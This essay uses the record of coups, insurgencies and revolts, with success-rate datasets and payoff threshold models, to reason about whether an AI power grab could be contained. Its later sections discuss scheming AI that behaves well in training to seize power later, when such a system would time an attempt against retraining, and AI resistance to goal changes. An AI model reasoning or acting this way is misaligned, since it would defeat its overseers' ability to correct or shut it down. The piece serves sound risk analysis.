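# Failed coups, rebellions and insurgencies as analogies for contained AI power grabs

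## What the comparison with human seizures of power is meant to test

Some writers on artificial intelligence use the history of human attempts to seize power to think about a possible future attempt by AI systems to take power from humans. In that history, army officers have arrested presidents, guerrillas have fought governments for decades, slaves have risen against their owners, and small expeditions have brought down empires. These writers worry about misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on how companies train AI systems, describes an AI takeover in political terms, as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems".

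People who take the possibility of an AI power grab seriously disagree about how it would go. Some expect it to stop at a limited gain, such as stolen money or some occupied servers, because people would notice, shut the system down and tighten their defences. Others expect early gains to lead to more, because an AI system could use money to buy computing power and run more instances (separate running copies of one AI model), which could then earn more money and break into more computers. At the extreme, this could end in permanent disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Past coups, revolts and conquests are probably the closest thing to evidence on which pattern a contest for power tends to follow, though it is unclear how closely they resemble an AI power grab.

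### Carlsmith's six premises

The disagreement concerns a specific part of a well-known argument by Carlsmith (2021). In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he divided the case for concern into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (scientific research, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people and things would do for those plans. 65%.
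2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. 65%.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. 40%.
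6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. 95%.

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers not to rely heavily on the figures, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Coups and rebellions bear most directly on the fifth premise, which Thorstad (2026) labels Disempowerment in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The history of failed coups may help us understand what happens after someone has made a first grab for power and others have begun to respond, but not whether companies can build powerful AI systems or will want to.

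The total depends heavily on that premise. If Carlsmith's other five figures stay the same, a Disempowerment figure of 95% gives a total of about 12%, and a figure of 5% gives about 0.6%. Reviewers' estimates ranged even more widely. Open Philanthropy sought outside reviews of the report, which Carlsmith gathered in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* together with forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting public events. For Disempowerment, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 95%, the superforecasters' median was 5%, and the philosopher Thorstad gave 0.5%. Some of the disagreement about the total comes from other premises. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called Carlsmith's 5% total "much too low" and was also more pessimistic about the earlier premises. But a 190-fold difference between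 two careful readers on Disempowerment alone suggests that they are not drawing on any shared body of evidence about it.

### Why Disempowerment needs its own support

Carlsmith equates a trillion dollars of damage with about six Hurricane Katrinas. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion, and the pandemic did not end anyone's capacity to govern. He sees "a very big difference" between a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and does not think it a foregone conclusion that an AI power grab that causes the first will go on to cause the second.

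The dollar figure measures harm, which is a poor proxy for power. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but as Carlsmith points out, it is not trying to spread. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. It might also gain a lot of power while doing little damage, for example by selling services people want.

Thorstad argues that many writers start from the claim that power is useful for most goals and conclude, without enough argument, that AI systems will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people seek some money, but few do serious harm to others to get it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Similarly, a misaligned AI system might not seek a catastrophic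 amount of power. Thorstad is right that this stronger claim needs its own argument. His point is weaker once the fourth premise is true, since by then some systems have already done enormous harm to others in seeking power, though even those systems might not seek total power.

A system that seeks power may also fail to get it. Carlsmith lists what such a system would need, mostly things that humans guard or that take time to build: secrecy, computing power, money, automated factories, human labour and the ability to break into well-defended computers. A system that outperforms the best individual human may still not outperform the best human organisations with their own AI tools. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists disempowerment as a separate claim that comes after misalignment and power-seeking. Her review covers the evidence for those two,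 but even very strong evidence for them would not establish whether the power-seeking succeeds.

### Correction after early failures

Carlsmith calls it "correction" when people notice an AI system seeking power and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. Some corrections would be easy, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove.

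He thinks correction may well be enough. Weak systems will probably misbehave first, where people can catch them, in incidents he calls warning shots. A serious one could set off a wider reaction, with companies recalling products, legislatures passing laws and governments signing agreements. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, perhaps larger than was wise.

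But Carlsmith gives three reasons not to rely on warning shots. First, noticing a problem does not solve it, and a quick fix may only hide it. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at foreseeing which attempts would fail, so warnings may become rarer while the underlying problem remains, and people may mistake this for success. Third, some developers will continue despite knowing the danger, for profit or for fear of falling behind. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s but emissions continued. There will also be less time to correct problems if AI capabilities rise very fast.

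Carlsmith notes that a world that has reached the fourth premise has already failed to respond adequately to smaller incidents. Such a world is presumably less likely to correct the next one than a world picked at random.

Aschenbrenner (2021), a reviewer who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, challenged this picture in *Alignment report reviewer questions* and put the probability of Disempowerment at 20%. He argued that human societies consist of people, firms and states with conflicting aims, and that rivalry keeps them in check. Other states contain China despite its huge population and the world's second largest military, and law and markets keep Amazon more or less useful despite its great power. Misaligned AI systems would likewise face many rivals, including other AI systems, and if one began to wreak havoc, the US Navy could intercept shipments of computer chips.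 Aschenbrenner made exceptions for a system that suddenly leaps far ahead of all others, and for many systems that deceive people in the same way for years.

Carlsmith's main reply was that even if AI systems compete with one another for power, humans may not be among the competitors. Humans constantly check one another, and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens. He also thought Aschenbrenner was assuming that people would correct every grab for power short of a world takeover. An AI system that escaped onto the internet and quietly made money there might go uncorrected and become another lasting problem. He expected few helpful near misses, because an attempt would have to be frightening enough to halt a profitable industry worldwide but too weak to succeed.

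In his first reply, Carlsmith points out that Aschenbrenner's examples, China and Amazon, both depend on human workers. This reply seems to me too strong to set aside. Past seizures of power can help to show whether that dependence is what has kept powerful organisations in check.

### What "contained" covers

A contained power grab is an attempt by AI systems to gain power that ends, is reversed or is kept within limits before humanity loses control. It can still be a disaster. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sorted scenarios of lost control over AI by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Their mildest category, deviation, covers events that do some harm and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain, though this may take great effort or expense. Strict loss of control,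 such as human extinction, is permanent and maximally severe. A contained power grab could belong to either of the first two categories. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is uncertain, so their scale has no clear place for a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything.

Limiting a system without removing it is the least secure form of containment, because a stalled power grab can resume. Carlsmith considers cases in which humans cannot remove a misaligned system, or will not accept the harm that removal would cause, and end up sharing power with it. For example, a system might have so many backup copies that only shutting down the internet would destroy them all. He calls such a situation dire and doubts that it would last, since the system would still exist and still have reasons to seek more power.

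### Five kinds of contest

The historical cases fall into five kinds, which differ in who acts and from where.

| Contest | Who acts | From what position | Against whom | What counts as winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Soldiers or other state insiders | Inside the state, with access to its weapons and offices | The head of the executive | The head falls and the plotters, or someone they choose, govern |
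| Insurgency | An organised armed group | Outside the government, in a prolonged campaign | The government and its forces | The group takes the state, breaks away from it or forces major concessions |
| Slave revolt | People whom others hold as property | Inside the economy, doing work their owners need | The owners and the state behind them | The rebels gain lasting freedom, by escape, by agreement or by overthrowing the order |
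| Mass non-cooperation | Officials, workers or citizens | Inside the institutions that a ruler needs | A usurper or an established ruler | The ruler gives way or cannot govern |
| Conquest by a small force | An expedition far smaller than the population it attacks | Outside the society, often with local allies | A whole state or empire | The newcomers establish lasting rule |

A coup attempt is an illegal and overt move to unseat the head of the executive. If the police uncover the plan first, or the plotters back out, it remains a coup plot. In a self-coup, by contrast, a leader already in office illegally extends their own power.

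Each kind resembles a different AI scenario. AI systems that work inside a company and turn against it have an insider's access, like officers in a coup. Copies that have escaped onto outside computers are closer to insurgents. A slave revolt is a possible analogy because owners would depend on the work their AI systems do, and conquest is another because a small force with better technology might defeat a much larger population. In mass non-cooperation, humans are the ones resisting, by refusing to work for AI systems that have seized power. That can work only while the AI systems need human labour, which is why automated factories matter so much on Carlsmith's list. An attempt could also begin as a coup inside a company and continue as an insurgency outside it.

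Victory in any of the five does not mean power over everyone. A successful coup changes the government of one country, and even the great conquests left most of the world untouched. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns nearly all of humanity, so the historical successes are smaller than the one he has in mind.

### From past cases to a judgement about AI

Two ideas from statistics help in applying past cases to a new one. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone chooses as comparable to the new case. A base rate is the share of those past cases that had a given outcome.

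Suppose a commuter wonders whether tomorrow's 7.40 train will be late. It was late on 30 of the last 200 weekdays, a base rate of 15%. But snow is forecast, and the train was late on six of the ten snowy mornings in that period, or 60%. Those mornings look more like tomorrow, but there are only ten of them. If the railway is also bringing in new engines tomorrow, no past morning matches, and the commuter has to ask why snow delayed the old trains. Frozen points on the track would stop the new engines too, but if the problem was that the old engines would not start in the cold, the past delays may be little help in predicting tomorrow's.

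Writers dispute which reference class suits AI systems. One useful way to test any comparison is to identify the feature that decided the historical outcome and ask whether AI systems would share it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, contrasts traditional coups, which need many human conspirators, with a coup that a small group could carry out using highly advanced AI. The plotters in that example are people, but the same reasoning applies to AI systems acting for themselves. If coups fail mainly because someone in a large conspiracy talks, then replacing conspirators with copies of one model removes the main cause of failure. If they fail mainly because the rest of the army declines to follow, a smaller conspiracy helps much less. The same fact about AI can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on why coups fail.

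A historical analogy can reveal an unstated assumption, as Carlsmith's chimpanzee analogy did with Aschenbrenner's rivals. It can also limit an intuition. For example, the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 counts against the belief that an established order cannot collapse quickly. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende that day and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the coup to illustrate how suddenly an established system can lose control to an opponent with different aims, but notes that humans carried out every part of it.

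Chile shows that such a seizure of power can succeed, but not how often, and an author could have given the opposite impression by choosing a coup that collapsed the same day. Estimating a probability requires counting the failures as well as the successes, allowing for plots that never became attempts, and having a reason to think that the same causes would operate with AI. Even a long list of failed coups would be weak evidence that AI power grabs would fail if most of those coups failed because junior officers refused to follow and the AI systems did not need them.

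## How often coup attempts succeed, and what the datasets count

About half of the coup attempts recorded since 1950 have succeeded. This figure comes mainly from a dataset by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, and it depends on what they counted as an attempt and as a success. Both choices affect how well the figure applies to AI systems. For example, the dataset leaves out plots that the authorities uncovered before anyone acted, and an AI company that caught a system planning a power grab would be in much the same position.

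### How Powell and Thyne built their list

Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count only coup attempts led by state insiders. They exclude cases where a foreign army topples a ruler but include insiders who had foreign help, as in Iran in 1953, when the CIA backed the Iranians who overthrew Prime Minister Mosaddeq. They also include attempts by civilian members of the government, such as Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 attempt failed because he could not win support across the military. A list of only military coups would omit failures like his and overstate how often coups succeed.

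Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 removed President Gorbachev for only three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered an older test, whether the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing, but this requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. For example, the leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania held elections and barred members of the military from standing, which may have been their plan all along.

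To find cases, they merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 entries. Matching up entries that lacked exact dates left 1,259 alleged coups to check, and only 450 of these survived. A search of major media added seven more. The discarded events included:

- 171 for which they could find no evidence
- 167 with no open move against the executive, mostly plots and rumours
- 153 that were really fighting by insurgents
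- 52 self-coups

The dataset excludes plots for two reasons. Major news sources often miss them, and governments have an incentive to invent them as an excuse for repression. In October 2000, for instance, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is unclear whether the officers would have acted.

Because of these exclusions, the success rate is most relevant to AI systems that turn openly against an organisation from the inside. It is less relevant to systems that illegally extend authority they already hold, which would look more like the 52 self-coups.

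### About one in two

Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Later updates have barely changed the rate. VOA's *By The Numbers* gives 492 attempts in Powell and Thyne's data up to 3 October 2023, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of how leaders lose office, gives 245 successes up to 2024. The total will probably change soon, because on 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and warned of "substantial revisions" in the following weeks.

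Other scholars get similar results with different rules. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) introduced the Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers only coups by military officers and counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days. The dataset drops 34 of Powell and Thyne's cases and adds 37 others, but its success rate is less than two percentage points lower than theirs. The paper also compares its totals with those of several other researchers, including Singh, De Bruin, and Marshall and Marshall. The table includes these totals and those from the Cline Center's registry, a broader count from the University of Illinois.

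| Dataset | Years | Events | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center, overt attempts only | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |

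The agreement between these datasets is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Albrecht and colleagues, for example, started from Powell and Thyne's list. If the earlier lists all missed the same obscure failures, the later ones probably missed many of them too.

Powell and Thyne checked for this kind of bias by testing whether the alleged coups they could not verify were concentrated in certain regions or decades, as one would expect if Western newspapers had ignored some places. They found no statistically significant pattern. But the test covers only events that at least one earlier scholar had listed, so it would miss a barracks revolt that ended within hours and that no scholar listed.

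### Variation by region, country and period

Africa and the Americas account for 314 of the 457 coup attempts up to 2010, while Europe accounts for only 12. Success rates vary much less by region, at 52% in Africa, 48% in the Americas, 46% in the Middle East and 56% in Asia. Europe's rate was 33%, but that represents only four of 12 attempts.

Success rates vary more between individual countries. In the updated data, 11 of Bolivia's 23 attempts by 2023 succeeded, as did nine of Haiti's 13 and seven of Argentina's 20. With so few attempts per country, chance could explain much of these differences. The plotters' position probably matters more than the country, since senior insiders succeed far more often than junior officers.

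Coup attempts have become much rarer. They peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, and fell after the Cold War. Albrecht and colleagues count an average of about eight and a half attempts a year in the second half of the twentieth century and three a year from 2000 to 2017.

Coup attempts can become rarer without becoming less likely to succeed. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, or 67%. They reasonably took this as a sign that coups remained a serious threat, but it is weak evidence that coups had become easier. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, 12 or more of 18 would succeed about 12% of the time.

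### Plots that never became attempts

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes many of the plots that Powell and Thyne left out. Its February 2026 version lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% for overt attempts alone (472 of 880) and 41% if known conspiracies are included (472 of 1,161). The 54% is not directly comparable with Powell and Thyne's 50%, because the Center uses a broader definition that includes some rebel-led events and some self-coups.

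The share of plots that succeed is probably lower than 41%. A successful coup is very hard to miss, because the country has a new ruler. A plot that officers discuss and then drop may leave no arrests, documents or witnesses willing to talk, so the cases missing from the datasets are almost all failures.

Nobody knows how many plots were undiscovered or abandoned, so their effect on the success rate is uncertain. If there was one such plot for every known conspiracy, the rate would fall to 33%. If there were as many as all 1,161 events in the registry, it would fall to 20%.

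The registry's growth gives some support to this reasoning. The Cline Center's earlier version, which ran to 2023, had 443 realized coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. Two updates since then have added a net 161 events, only 29 of them realized coups, and the share of all listed events that succeeded has fallen from 44% to 41%. Most of the additions are earlier events that the registry hadn't listed. According to the Cline Center's version history, 66 came from cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus, another global dataset of coups, by Chin, Carter and Wright. Closer study of the same decades therefore mostly turned up failures and plots.

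Governments made up some of the recorded conspiracies, which creates an error in the other direction. If half of the 281 were invented, the rate would rise from 41% to 46%. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* addresses this by coding "plotted" and "alleged" coups separately. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for every event, which should remove some inventions, though two newspapers can repeat the same official claim.

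Coders must also judge whether an event was a plot or an attempt. The Center first classed the events of December 2022 in Brazil as an attempted coup and later reclassified them as a conspiracy. In February 2026 it mistakenly labelled an event dated 26 November 2025, the day of Guinea-Bissau's coup, as a conspiracy. It issued a corrected version a week later.

The right starting figure for AI depends on the question. In Carlsmith's fifth premise, AI systems have already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, so they have presumably moved into the open, and the rate for overt attempts is the closer match. An estimate of what happens after an AI system first starts to plan a power grab should also count plots, including those that a developer catches and those that the system gives up. Applying the 50% figure to that earlier stage would overstate the plotters' chances.

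### The run of coups since 2020

Powell and Thyne's data show an average of about one successful coup a year worldwide in the decade before 2021, according to NoonPost. In 2021 there were five, four of them in Africa. The Council on Foreign Relations counted eleven successful military takeovers in Africa between 2020 and the end of 2025, eight of them in West Africa.

Three coup attempts came within eight weeks in late 2025, and two succeeded. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* describes how a mass uprising of young people in Madagascar in October led an elite army unit, CAPSAT, to oust President Andry Rajoelina and install Colonel Michael Randrianirina. In November, officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló after an election that both he and the main opposition leader claimed to have won. In December, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had taken power.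 A few hours later, the president declared that the coup had been foiled (Newsday, 2025).

Counts of failures are less reliable, even for events this recent. *Coup Contagion?* counts Benin as Africa's fifth failed coup since 2020, which gives a success rate of 11 in 16, or 69%. But Index on Censorship reports that Powell had already counted five failures between 2021 and 2023: two in Sudan and one each in Niger, Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe. Adding Benin and a failed attempt in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2024 makes at least seven, and with the same eleven successes the rate drops to 61%. If a count of such recent events can miss two failures, the record for the 1950s is presumably missing many more.

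Niger's attempt of August 2026 also failed, which lowers the success rate to 58%. There are too few cases to show that plotters have become better at seizing power. The main change since 2020 is in how often they try.

### What happens after the first week

A coup counts as a success once its leaders have held power for seven days, even if they lose it soon after. In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in January 2022 and lost it to Ibrahim Traoré that September. In Mali, Assimi Goïta led a coup in 2020 and then overthrew the interim government in 2021. These two countries account for four of the eleven successes. When a government takes power in a coup and soon falls to another, both coups count as successes, so instability can make coups look more rewarding than they are.

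The winners may also turn on one another. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of Egypt, where Colonel Nasser led the 1952 coup with General Naguib among the plotters, then led another in 1954 to push Naguib aside.

allAfrica's *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix*, an analysis of 222 coup events in Africa from 1960 to 2024, finds that roughly seven in ten countries with one successful coup went on to have a second, and that the median time to the next coup shortened with each one. These findings suggest that a successful coup often makes it easier for the next group to take power. They don't measure how long the average coup government lasts, since the second coup may have removed a later, elected government.

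General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023, blaming him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents, and has since extended military rule to at least 2030. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought his forces in the capital for several hours. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou argues that juntas like Tchiani's concentrate power without improving security, while junior officers suffer the consequences of the war and have little say in how it is fought. The 2023 coup gave Tchiani control of the state but also made him responsible for a war that was turning his own soldiers against him.

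This counts against a simple version of the view that early success leads to more success. A coup leader gains money, weapons and offices that make the next step easier, but his subordinates have just seen that a ruler can be overthrown.

Some coup governments, however, entrench themselves. Eurasia Review's *Africa* reports that junta leaders often delay elections far beyond the regional average of 2.4 years, and Tchiani survived the attempt against him. A seven-day rule treats his government and Damiba's the same.

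### One state among many

Every coup in these datasets took place in one country, and other countries could intervene and sometimes decided the outcome. The attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force stepped in, according to ADF, a magazine on African security. In Niger, loyalists regained control only with the support of Russia's Africa Corps, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). Outsiders can also help plotters, as the CIA did in Iran, or remove them years later. Idi Amin's 1971 coup in Uganda counts as a success, even though Tanzania's army drove him out in 1979.

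CFR's *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) is a playbook for American officials responding to a coup abroad, and it stresses the early hours of the crisis.

An AI takeover of the kind Carlsmith describes would have to overcome nearly all states, so no outside power would be left to reverse it. It would also be much harder than the average coup. If AI systems had to win ten contests for control of a state, each with an independent 50% chance of success, they would win all ten about once in a thousand tries. But the contests would not be independent. Control of one powerful state could help the AI systems take the next, and copies of the same model might already be at work in several governments. The first seizure would also warn everyone else, and we cannot determine from the data on coups whether that warning would outweigh the AI systems' advantages.

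## When plotters decide to act, and why success rates sit near one half

Plotters choose when to launch a coup, and most of the time they don't launch one. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) compares Powell and Thyne's 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an attempt occurred in about 4% of country-years. The observed attempts are therefore not a random sample of possible coups, and this selection effect may change what the 50% success rate means.

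Suppose climbers set out for a summit as soon as they think they have an 80% chance of reaching it. If they judge their chances well, about 80% of climbs will succeed on both easy and hard mountains, but there will be fewer climbs on the hard ones. So the success rate reflects how cautious the climbers are rather than how hard the mountain is.

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win*, a theoretical working paper, that coup plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate measures how much risk they accept for the reward, not the strength of the government. He uses this to explain why the rate is near one half, why it has barely moved while attempts have become much rarer, and why it is highest for the plotters with the least firepower. A government that became harder to overthrow would face fewer attempts, but those attempts would succeed about as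 often. Poorly armed plotters might do well because they wait for an unusually good opening.

If Capozza is right, we can infer little from the 50% figure about how hard it is to overthrow a government, and even less about how hard an AI takeover would be.

### A simple threshold

A short calculation shows how such a threshold could arise. It is an illustration, much simpler than Capozza's own model. Let p be the probability that a coup succeeds, G the plotters' gain if it does, and L their loss if it fails. Doing nothing leaves them where they are, which counts as zero. A coup is worth attempting when the expected gain at least covers the expected loss:

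p × G ≥ (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to p ≥ L / (G + L).

The threshold is 50% if the gain from success (G) equals the loss from failure (L), 75% if the loss is three times the gain, and 10% if the gain is nine times the loss.

Zhu uses the same calculation and treats the two stakes as roughly equal because nobody can put a precise value on ruling a country or on losing one's life. This reason is weak, since two unknown quantities need not be equal. Inferring equal stakes from the 50% success rate and then using them to explain that rate would also be circular.

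The threshold is also only a minimum. Plotters who would act at a 50% chance of success will also act if a president's trip abroad suddenly raises their chance from 30% to 80%. Success rates match the threshold only if the plotters' chances improve gradually and they act as soon as their chances reach it. Otherwise, plotters who judge their chances well should succeed at a rate above their threshold.

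The simple version takes p as given. Capozza instead treats a coup as a problem of coordination within the elite, where a person's weight depends on arms, command and proximity, and numbers alone add nothing. The plotters' chances depend on who joins them, which depends partly on what people expect the winners to do to the losers. A reputation for savagery helps a coup up to a point, but purges also hurt those who carry them out, and a junta that people fear too much is not worth joining. In the extreme case, the state becomes worthless and the risk of a coup disappears. In the simple formula, too, the threshold rises to 100% as G falls to zero.

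### Testing the threshold against the record

Some evidence suggests that plotters respond to their odds. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation by the same author as *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, uses a statistical model that accounts for selection and finds that the anticipated chance of success significantly affects whether coups occur. Coup attempts have also declined over a long period while their success rate has changed little, which fits Capozza's account.

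But it fits other accounts too. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) finds the same pattern in the Cline Center's data and explains it with a different model. In that model, an attempt occurs whenever a successful coup would, on average, benefit the people who took part. Each potential participant then receives imperfect information about the regime's strength and joins if the chance of success is at least 1 / (1 + b/k), where b is the benefit of success and k is the loss from failure. This threshold equals L / (G + L), but it applies to each person's decision to join a coup, not the plotters' decision to launch one.

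In Capozza's model, a stronger government faces fewer coup attempts but the same success rate, while in Baker and colleagues' model it faces the same number of attempts but defeats more of them. When Baker and colleagues simulated somewhat weaker regimes, the number of attempts stayed at 398 while successes rose from 173 to about 200. Their model assumes that a regime's strength doesn't affect the number of attempts, so this result isn't evidence against Capozza.

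In their estimates from the real data, national income, economic growth, democracy and the age of the regime all help to predict whether anyone attempts a coup, but none consistently predicts the regime's strength once an attempt begins. This is roughly what we would expect from Capozza's account. Baker and colleagues instead point to the small sample, since they could estimate regime strength only from the few years with a coup.

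They class 198 of their 839 coups as weak because the registry labels them conspiratorial, and none of these succeeded. Many were probably plots that the authorities stopped before launch. The plotters in those cases did not choose the timing, so their failures don't show at what odds they would have acted.

A common threshold of one half fits individual countries less well. None of Venezuela's 13 attempts in Zhu's table succeeded. If each attempt had an independent, even chance of success, 13 straight failures would happen about once in 8,000 cases. Some of the attempts were probably linked, but many of the plotters probably either misjudged their chances or were willing to act on poor ones.

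An overall success rate of 50% could also come from two different groups. If half of all plotters acted on a 10% chance of success and the other half waited for 90%, half of all attempts would succeed, though nobody would have a threshold of one half. This matters for AI because some systems may be able to wait much longer than others.

### Plotters who cannot afford to wait

Doing nothing is not always safe. An officer who expects a purge may lose his command, his freedom or his life if he stays loyal. If waiting would cost him W, he should act when his expected result is no worse than that loss:

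p × G − (1 − p) × L ≥ −W, which gives p ≥ (L − W) / (G + L).

If G and L both equal 1 and W equals 0.8, the threshold falls from 50% to 10%, so the officer would act even if he expected to fail nine times out of ten. If W is as large as L, he has nothing to lose, and any chance of success is enough for him to act.

Zhu gives Idi Amin's 1971 coup in Uganda as an example of a coup for self-preservation. President Milton Obote was trying to remove Amin from his military command, and Amin overthrew him first. Plotters with a low threshold will act on poor odds, but their actual odds may be good, so Amin's success is consistent with the calculation.

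This may also help explain Capozza's conclusion that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them. If a ruler purges officers more or less at random, loyalty gives them no protection and they all have a reason to act soon. If the ruler punishes only those who plot, the rest can safely wait.

### Plotters who gain by waiting

Other plotters expect their position to improve. They may expect a promotion soon or know that a loyal regiment will soon leave the capital. If waiting is worth V to them, they should act now only if p is at least (L + V) / (G + L).

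Suppose again that G and L both equal 1. If the plotters wait a year, their chance of success will be 90%, but there is a 5% risk that the police will discover them first, which would be as bad for them as a failed coup. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05, or 0.71, so they should act today only if their chance of success is already at least about 86%. If the risk of discovery is 30%, the threshold falls to 63%, so plotters who are less able to keep their plans secret should act at much lower odds.

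The German officers who plotted against Hitler in 1944 had reasons both to wait and to act quickly. On 11 July, Claus von Stauffenberg took explosives to a meeting with Hitler but did not set them off, because the plotters also wanted to kill Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who was absent. By 20 July the Gestapo had arrested some of their associates, which made further delay much more dangerous. Stauffenberg set off the bomb that day even though Himmler was absent again. Hitler survived, and the coup collapsed that night.

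### When a misaligned AI would act

A misaligned AI system that makes plans would also have to choose when to act. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether such a system might perform well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems, which he calls "scheming". A schemer is like an officer who serves loyally while waiting for a better moment to act. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human system that has coherent goals, understands its own training and was trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks.

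Carlsmith doubts that a system can reliably protect its goals from training by performing well, as the usual story assumes. Training may keep changing the goals anyway. Even if they survive, the system may not gain enough power, or be likely enough to gain it, to justify what it gives up by not pursuing its goals directly.

In this calculation, retraining is the AI equivalent of a purge. If retraining will soon erase a system's goals, it stands to lose a lot by waiting, so it might act on a 10% chance of success and usually fail. If good behaviour protects its goals, it might wait until it has a 90% chance. Developers could then see many failed attempts, all by systems that could not wait. These failures would be poor evidence about how a patient system's attempt would go. This adds to Carlsmith's earlier worry that warning shots will become rarer as systems get better at foreseeing failure.

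An AI system may lose less than it seems when a newer model replaces it. Carlsmith considers the possibility that AI systems will have similar goals by default, or that they will value power for AI systems in general. A colonel about to retire cannot usually count on his replacement to carry out the coup, but an AI system that expected its successor to share its goals could leave the attempt to that successor, which would probably be more capable.

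AI companies routinely replace old models with better ones, whether or not the old ones have misbehaved. This may lead misaligned models to act early if their successors would have different goals, since good behaviour would no more protect them than it would in an indiscriminate purge. Early attempts would probably help developers catch misaligned models while they are still weak, although even a 10% chance of success per attempt makes an eventual success likely over many attempts.

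### How legal rights could change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law gives capable misaligned systems too little reason to wait. Companies own the AI systems they build. A company has a strong incentive to shut down or reprogram even a partly misaligned system, because one whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The system therefore has a strong incentive to resist. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing AI models resisted attempts to change their goals.

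They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Threats of punishment would do little to deter a system that already expects its owner to shut it down. It has little more to lose, so its threshold for acting is close to zero.

As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People could, for example, offer a system computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would gain from such trades, and an attack would end them. Salib and Goldstein reject a legal right not to be shut down, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because it would benefit AI systems only by making people worse off.

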